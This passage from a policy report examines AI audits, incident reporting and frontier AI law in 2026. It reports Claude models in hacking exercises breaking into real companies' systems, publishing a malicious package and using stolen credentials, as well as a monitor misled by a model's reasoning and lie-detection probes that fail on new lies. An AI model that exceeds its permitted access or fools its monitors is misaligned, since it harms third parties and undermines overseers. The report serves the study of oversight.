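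The value of access also depended on the model. Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A rule that set the same access for every developer could therefore require too much from some and too little from others.

These scores fell when the kind of lie changed. Goyal and colleagues tested the trained probes on models that denied knowing an answer, changed their answer under pressure or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On answers changed under pressure, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data usually made the probes slightly worse on new lies, perhaps because they had learned the details of the original lies too closely. This is worrying for real audits because an auditor does not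 know in advance what kind of lie to expect.

Goyal and colleagues cite *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. Auditors with black-box access can send queries and read the answers but cannot see inside the model. The results on manipulation support the paper's argument, and so does an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues describe. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

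But the paper's title is too broad if it covers every audit. An auditor measuring a fairness gap may learn more from another hundred queries than from the model's internals, provided the developer answers honestly. The auditor needs access to detect manipulation, even if the fairness calculation does not require it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over resources, for example by trading access for data. Any such bargain should leave auditors with enough access to check that the data are real.

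The simulations are limited because the classifiers had only five inputs and the lies came from a benchmark. The probes were also trained on thousands of examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. The experiments did not vary access to documents or staff, which an auditor would need to find out why a company released a model.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who checks the auditors

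Auditors with enough access to find a fault must also be free to report it. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the client can refuse to hire it again, even if the fee does not depend on the result. Rules in other industries treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. If every client paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want research on other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the company being audited. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire auditors.

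METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Even without a fee, it still depends on the companies' goodwill. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR admitted that its need for strong working relationships had affected its judgement. It had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it had avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but a team that needs the company's laptops, offices and permission to enter can hardly avoid some operational dependence.

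Limiting an audit's scope can protect a company as effectively as money can. If the hospital's developer had limited its auditor to weapons risks, even an honest, expert auditor would have missed the deleted files. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own methods, widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected, and list every exclusion in the report with the reason for it.

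Auditors can be careless or biased too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair. The United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the power to inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. California has begun to set standards for such organisations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

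Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. Such ties might compromise an evaluator's independence by inclining it to exaggerate dangers, while dependence on a company might incline it to play them down. The two biases would not necessarily cancel out. An oversight board could check for either bias by comparing an evaluator's conclusions with its evidence.

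### The dispute over publication in October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

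The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators. Another would have barred evaluators from working inside two AI companies at once. This restriction might protect secrets, but it would make it harder for evaluators to compare companies or to learn from one about dangers at another.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and redacted only confidential information. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter asking for broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of findings.

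On 15 October Anthropic announced new terms for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the model's architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the removed material.

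METR has the most access of Anthropic's evaluators, and the others have weaker rights. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

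A company that cannot block an auditor's conclusion can still weaken it through redactions, because readers may see an alarming finding without the evidence for it. Apollo's terms at OpenAI address part of this problem. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An outside arbitrator who could read the full text would be a better safeguard, and Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation or arbitration for such disagreements.

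### Do audits give false comfort?

An audit might do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose the hospital had bought the file-deleting model and stopped making backups because an independent team had audited the model. If the team had tested only for weapons risks, the audit would have left the hospital worse off.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluator METR, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety before the science can support it. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Good benchmark scores may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

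Researchers who spoke to NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) had similar doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it is "very difficult" to learn much from tests about how a model will behave in other settings. The size of the audit team is another limitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that any assurance auditors claim about areas they never reached is "sampling error dressed up".

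Supporters of auditing can reply that an audit can be useful without certifying that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that government testers in Britain and the United States found problems before some releases, which the developers then fixed. Audits are also better at proving that a fault exists than at ruling one out, since one wrongly deleted file proves that a model can delete files wrongly, while 1,000 clean runs leave a good deal of doubt about whether it can. Without outside auditors, people would have to rely on the developer's own assessment, which has most of the same scientific weaknesses and a conflict of interest.

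An audit is informative if it reports evidence, but not if it only gives a seal of approval. A hospital manager who sees the word "audited" learns almost nothing. The manager would learn much more from a report that gives its assurance level, lists what the auditors did not examine, and expires when the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend all three. Even so, most customers will never read the report, and a company's marketing department has an incentive to shorten it to "audited".

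### What audits assess on each dimension

An audit of a developer could cover some of the five dimensions of accountability much better than others.

| Dimension | Coverage | What an auditor can check | What the auditor cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Direct | Whether published claims match internal tests and records | Whether the people who need the information understand it |
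| Liability | None | Nothing about penalties or lost business, though courts can use the findings as evidence | Whether the developer will pay for the harm it causes |
| Controllability | Indirect | Who has formal power to stop a release, and whether anyone has tested the procedure | Whether the company would obey a costly order it disagreed with |
| Responsibility | Direct | Whether the developer followed the law, professional standards and its own framework | Whether those rules are strict enough, unless the auditor also judges the rules |
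| Responsiveness | Indirect | Whether tests reveal harms such as encouragement of self-harm, and whether figures on complaints are accurate | What affected people want or need, unless somebody asks them |

METR's work has mostly concerned transparency and responsibility, because it compares companies' statements about risk with internal evidence and with the companies' own thresholds. Auditors could do more to assess responsiveness without any new science. An auditor with access to every flaw report a developer has received could check that the developer's average repair time includes flaws that are still open.

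## What incident reports count and what they miss

Auditors can look for a fault before it hurts anyone, but incident reports, which record what has already gone wrong, can reveal faults that no auditor thought to test for. In November 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added a case much like the hospital's to its public register, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. During a routine editing task, Claude had deleted a syllabus and a year's worth of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who later recovered the files. The monitor finds its cases in the news, so the incident might never have appeared there if it had happened to someone less prominent.

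### Registers, confidential reports and disclosures

News-based registers are one of three main ways to report an incident.

| | Public register | Confidential report to an authority | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Journalists, in effect; some registers also accept cases from anyone | The developer, and sometimes members of the public | The developer |
| What triggers a report | News of a harm or a possible harm | A definition in law | The developer's own judgement |
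| What it contains | A summary, categories and links to sources | A few facts that the law requires | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Who reads it | Anyone | The authority and the officials it shares the report with | Anyone |

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, covers harms and near harms. Anyone can submit a case, and people review each one before adding it. By mid-November 2026 the database's numbering had reached 1828. The OECD's monitor, which uses software to collect cases, had about 18,935, roughly ten times as many.

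Part of the difference is that the OECD also counts hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. Its entries for two days in November include a forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. AI also writes the explanation for each classification, and these explanations are not always consistent. One entry describes "significant financial fraud" in Hyderabad, but the monitor classifies it as a hazard because "no realized harm is reported".

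A rise in the number of entries doesn't necessarily mean that AI is causing more harm. Atherton's roundups for the AI Incident Database listed 108 new cases for the three months to January 2026 and 148 for May to July, an increase of 37%. But many of the events were older, and at least 15 of the 148 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that the database's editor had seen reports of fake election videos there and decided to search the local press for earlier cases.

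The registers are also a poor guide to how particular developers behave. The two largest groups among the 148 cases were scams (27) and political manipulation (25), where the source often can't tell whose model the culprits used. In case 1828, AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group, during another organisation's safety tests. Epoch did not name the models or their developers in its report because it had not verified which were involved.

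### A common form for reports

Reports from different countries would be easier to combine if they recorded the same facts. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) proposed a form for this on behalf of the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept those that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added others that supplied essential details. The resulting form has 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory.

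The form uses the OECD's definition of an incident, in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates rights. Regulators in Brazil and Japan could use a shared form to tell whether they were seeing the same fault. But the form is less suited to explaining why a model failed, and Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may want separate guidelines for asking people with privileged access about the causes.

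### What the law requires developers to report

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, better known as SB 53, has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" since 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
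2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

To count as a catastrophe under the law, an incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

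The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four triggers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, and its accompanying code of practice sets deadlines for developers that sign the code.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | The four events above | The same four events | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
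| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | Under the Act, without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
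| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The ambulance case shows how much the definitions differ. In California or New York, the developer would probably not have to report the 40 deaths. Even 400 deaths would not meet the second trigger, because sending an ambulance to the wrong street is not one of the three kinds of conduct. The families could argue that the model was out of control, but neither state's law defines "loss of control". In the EU, a single death can require a report, and a developer that had signed the code would have ten days to file it after learning that its model was involved.

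Neither California's nor New York's law requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody is hurt, and by then it might be too late to prevent further harm. The EU's code treats such a theft as a cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. An earlier version of New York's law covered stolen weights and critical failures of technical or administrative controls, according to National Law Review. The legislature removed these triggers when it brought the law closer to California's.

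A narrow definition means officials can read every report and developers don't have to file one whenever a chatbot gives bad advice. But it also means the authority learns of most dangers only after a disaster. Only the fourth trigger doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm, and the developer is the first to judge whether the deception materially increased the risk.

The deadlines also depend on the developer noticing an incident. A company that discovers in August what its model did in January still has 15 days to report it under California's law, and incidents it never discovers go unreported. Both states require large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents, which gives them some duty to look, but developers choose the method themselves. In both states, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to report, though smaller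 frontier developers have the same duty. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### What the public learns from confidential reports

A report in either state need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Neither state requires the developer to include the cause or how long the incident went undetected. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, so a journalist cannot get one through a records request.

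Each state will instead publish an annual summary without company names. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no earlier summary, and the state's reporting portal gives no running total, so the public does not yet know whether anyone has reported a critical safety incident.

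Even a published total may be hard to interpret. If California announces zero incidents, developers may have had none, detected none, or had several that did not meet the definition. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, says that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Why counts do not rank companies

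Suppose that two companies report every incident they choose to disclose to the same register.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 300 |
| Share the firm detects | 80% | 30% |
| Incidents detected | 80 | 90 |
| Share of those it reports | 90% | 40% |
| Reports filed | 72 | 36 |

Firm B has three times as many incidents but files half as many reports, so ranking the firms by reports gives the wrong order. Better monitoring could also make Firm B look worse. If it detected 80% of its incidents, it would file 96 reports (300 × 0.8 × 0.4) instead of 36, even though its models were no more dangerous than before.

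An outsider who knew what share of incidents a firm detects, and what share of those it reports, could calculate the true number from its reports. The share reported is fairly easy to check, because an auditor can compare the firm's internal log with its reports. The share detected is harder to check, since nobody has a list of the incidents the firm missed. One way to estimate it is to plant known failures and count how many the monitors catch. Anthropic did something similar when it ran its new monitors on real incidents from its cybersecurity tests. It reported in September 2026 that one type of monitor missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as if nothing real was at stake.

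Even the true numbers would not show whose product is safer, because the firms may differ in size. Suppose Firm A's models carried out 10 million tasks in the year and Firm B's carried out 60 million:

Firm A: 100 ÷ 10 million = 10 incidents per million tasks

Firm B: 300 ÷ 60 million = 5 incidents per million tasks

Firm B now looks twice as safe. A hospital choosing between the products would care most about this rate, if the tasks were similar to its own. People who never use either product have more reason to care about the total, because Firm B still causes three times as many incidents. Public registers seldom have the figures for either comparison. The OECD's monitor divides its count by the volume of news about AI, which can grow without anyone using AI more.

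### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later and found three incidents the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. It disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September.

All four happened in exercises in which Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

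| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs, and reached several hundred rows of data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems |
| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised the target was real |
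| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task |

These incidents, as Anthropic describes them, do not seem to meet California's definition. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries and found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so the public might never have heard about them without a voluntary disclosure.

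Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also included a number that most incident reports lack, the total number of runs searched. The three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs. The company later found that it had overlooked some runs with internet access, including the one from January, and it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Its two searches give very different rates:

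6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 4.3 per 100,000

7 ÷ 481 million ≈ 1.5 per 100 million

The rate fell almost 3,000-fold even though the number of known bad runs had risen. The larger search included many transcripts in which nobody had told Claude to hack anything, and these carried much less of this risk. A more useful denominator would be the number of hacking exercises with an open internet connection. Neither rate measures how often Claude misbehaves for ordinary customers, who use it with safeguards that Anthropic had removed for the tests.

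The disclosures also show how a quick report can be wrong about the cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of the exercise. In September, after experiments that changed the evidence the models saw, it concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The OECD's register entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, attributes the intrusions to the misconfiguration. Counts of causes based on such registers may therefore rely on companies' first guesses.

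Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, especially because the new explanation was less flattering. It also released the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. But it chose what to investigate and when to publish, and it started looking only after a competitor's disclosure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5 in August. Even a company that discloses a lot may therefore need others to notice some of its failures.

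### What aviation does with near misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United flight was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses usually outnumber disasters, so they provide more to learn from, and people can act on them before anyone dies. AI developers have near misses too. When Anthropic reviewed its internal tests in August, it found that models had used several misconfigurations without compromising any system outside the test environment. Neither state law would normally require a developer to report such an event.

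After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their mistakes. It soon recognised that they might not confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a confidential report.
2. NASA's analysts read it and can contact the reporter with questions.
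3. They remove identifying details, warn the FAA or the industry about urgent dangers, and add some reports to a public database.
4. The FAA does not use the report to punish the reporter. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes. The FAA can still punish violations using evidence it obtains elsewhere, but people can report a mistake so that others learn from it without giving the regulator evidence against themselves.

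NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports but warns against using them to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. Airlines record their flights, so accident investigators can calculate accidents per million departures. AI developers know how many tasks their models perform, but outsiders rarely have figures detailed enough to calculate a similar rate.

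### A design for AI

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and considers, among other choices, whether a regulator or another government agency should run the system. A separate agency seems better for near misses at AI companies, because an engineer who notices that a model almost escaped a test may hesitate to tell an office that can help fine her employer. In New York, the office that receives critical incident reports has to consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue the company for a penalty.

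The aviation model would need changes for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same kinds of aircraft, so removing the names of the pilot and airline from a report usually hides who made a mistake. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a detailed account of a new kind of failure might identify the company. The agency might have to share the technical details with other developers under confidentiality rules and publish only a general lesson.

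Protection should also apply mainly to the people who report and to their reports. If it covered the conduct being reported, a company could release a model it knew was dangerous, report the first near miss and claim immunity.

Confidential reports cannot replace mandatory ones, because a company that has caused a death has the strongest reason to stay silent. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Mandatory reports should cover serious harm and a few clear warning signs, such as stolen model weights. Staff and outside testers could voluntarily report near misses, and citizens could report harms that the developer had missed or did not want to admit.

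The worst incidents also need to be investigated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This could take months, so METR also suggests narrower early investigations that would give the public the basic facts sooner. A legal deadline of a few days leaves companies enough time to give a warning but not to explain the cause, which is a reason to require a later report as well.

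### What incident reports cover on each dimension

Incident reports inform some of the five dimensions of accountability, but mostly for events that somebody noticed.

| Dimension | Coverage | What a report can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Direct | What went wrong, at least to the people who can read the report | Incidents that the developer missed or concealed |
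| Liability | Indirect | Who suffered harm and perhaps why, which can help a claim for damages | Whether the developer paid |
| Controllability | None | Usually nothing about outsiders' authority over the company | Whether anyone could have made the developer stop |
| Responsibility | Indirect | Signs that the developer broke a law or its own policy | Violations that did not lead to an incident |
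| Responsiveness | Indirect | Harm to people, and sometimes whether the developer warned them and fixed the fault | Gradual harms, such as dependence on a flattering chatbot, that never amount to a single event |

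## What laws and public commitments require and check

Governments require AI developers to do more than report incidents. Most of the other duties apply before anything goes wrong, but they do little good if nobody finds out when a company breaks them. For example, a developer might promise to test every new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons, then skip the test on one model to meet a launch date and report that the model passed. Whether anyone would catch this depends on who can look at the company's records.

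### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. It places four main duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million:

1. They write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year.
2. With each new model, they publish a transparency report that includes the results of their tests for catastrophic risk and a way for people to contact the company.
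3. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months.
4. They report critical safety incidents.

Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter transparency report and also have to report incidents.

Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, precautions, outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. Under the law, the company decides what to promise on each subject, including where to set the thresholds.

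The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks, and bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The developer that skipped its weapons test would therefore have broken two rules, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law does not require anyone to inspect the test records. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its description of the law is fair.

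SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires an anonymous way to report them. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that once an employee has shown a violation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, a group that late amendments narrowed, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer on the launch team who noticed the missing test might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

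*California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intent", not verified compliance. That is slightly unfair, because developers must publish test results as well as plans. But readers cannot tell whether a company ran the tests properly, or at all.

### What the first year has shown

SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while the state gathers evidence for later rules. In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach as "trust but verify", a principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They argue that rules written too early may entrench bad policies, while rules written too late leave people exposed.

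So far, California has trusted developers more than it has verified their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Their network is well informed but not wholly disinterested. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives developers' reports.

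The first year also exposed a gap in the law's coverage. OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face triggered no disclosure rule in SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The confidential quarterly risk summaries already cover internal use, but they are a poor substitute for monitoring a model while it runs.

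### Auditors before audits

An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a section on outside audits. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, left audits out of SB 53 but said they could return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register by 2029. Auditors can also apply for a higher, state-approved status, and the state must publish the criteria for it by May 2027.

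Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The main incentive they offer is that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if somebody sues over harm from a model. This might persuade a careful company to pay for an audit, but the developer that skipped its weapons test would have an obvious reason not to.

On 18 November Newsom proposed to go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These are only recommendations. Wiblin, who is campaigning for the plan, notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that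 the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

### New York and Illinois

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose duties much like California's. The bill legislators passed in 2025 also banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. A company could have violated that ban even while keeping every promise in its own framework. The amended law, like California's, mainly holds developers to their own frameworks.

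Illinois has chosen stronger verification. Its law requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An auditor could ask for the records of the weapons test and discover that none existed. But the audit might come months after the release, and it might find no violation if the company had never promised the test.

### The European Union

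The EU's AI Act requires every developer of general-purpose models, the versatile models behind chatbots and agents, to document its models, give information to the authorities and to businesses that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

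A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and send the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, a report on each of their most advanced models. They must also let outside evaluators test these models, unless they cannot find qualified evaluators or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in another way.

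The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that it can request documents, test models, demand corrections and impose fines. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be:

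3% × €20 billion = €600 million

California would have to prove hundreds of violations of SB 53 to reach a similar amount.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and went to companies including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety requests.

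Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Despite that title, a company can be fined for a misleading answer, and the AI Office can test a model itself if the answers are inadequate. If the office asked about weapons testing, the developer that skipped its weapons test would have to admit it or risk a second violation by lying.

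No fine appears to have followed yet. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that orders to correct a problem will outnumber large fines in the first year. He also thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine would.

The AI Office accepts anonymous reports from people who work with the developers, and complaints from businesses that build products on their models. But its complaints tool for the public does not cover developers' duties for general-purpose models. For example, a patient whose hospital relied on a faulty model could not use the tool to report the developer for neglecting these duties.

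### Proposed federal law

Congress has not passed a comparable national law. Tam says several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release, or ways to suspend dangerous systems. One of them, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development, a power California lacks under SB 53.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in September. Its head of federal affairs, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said the company wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. Requiring a court's approval takes longer than letting an official issue the order, but it would make it harder for a government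 to punish a company it dislikes.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic says Congress should do this only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and Mowshowitz argues that the draft fell well short of one. A weak federal law could cancel the Illinois audits before they begin.

President Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so supporters of regulation may need enough votes to override a veto. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the new Congress. Even if all of them voted for a bill, it would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

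### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
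3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company deals with their findings.

This is close to the three-layer system that banks use, with an outside auditor added.

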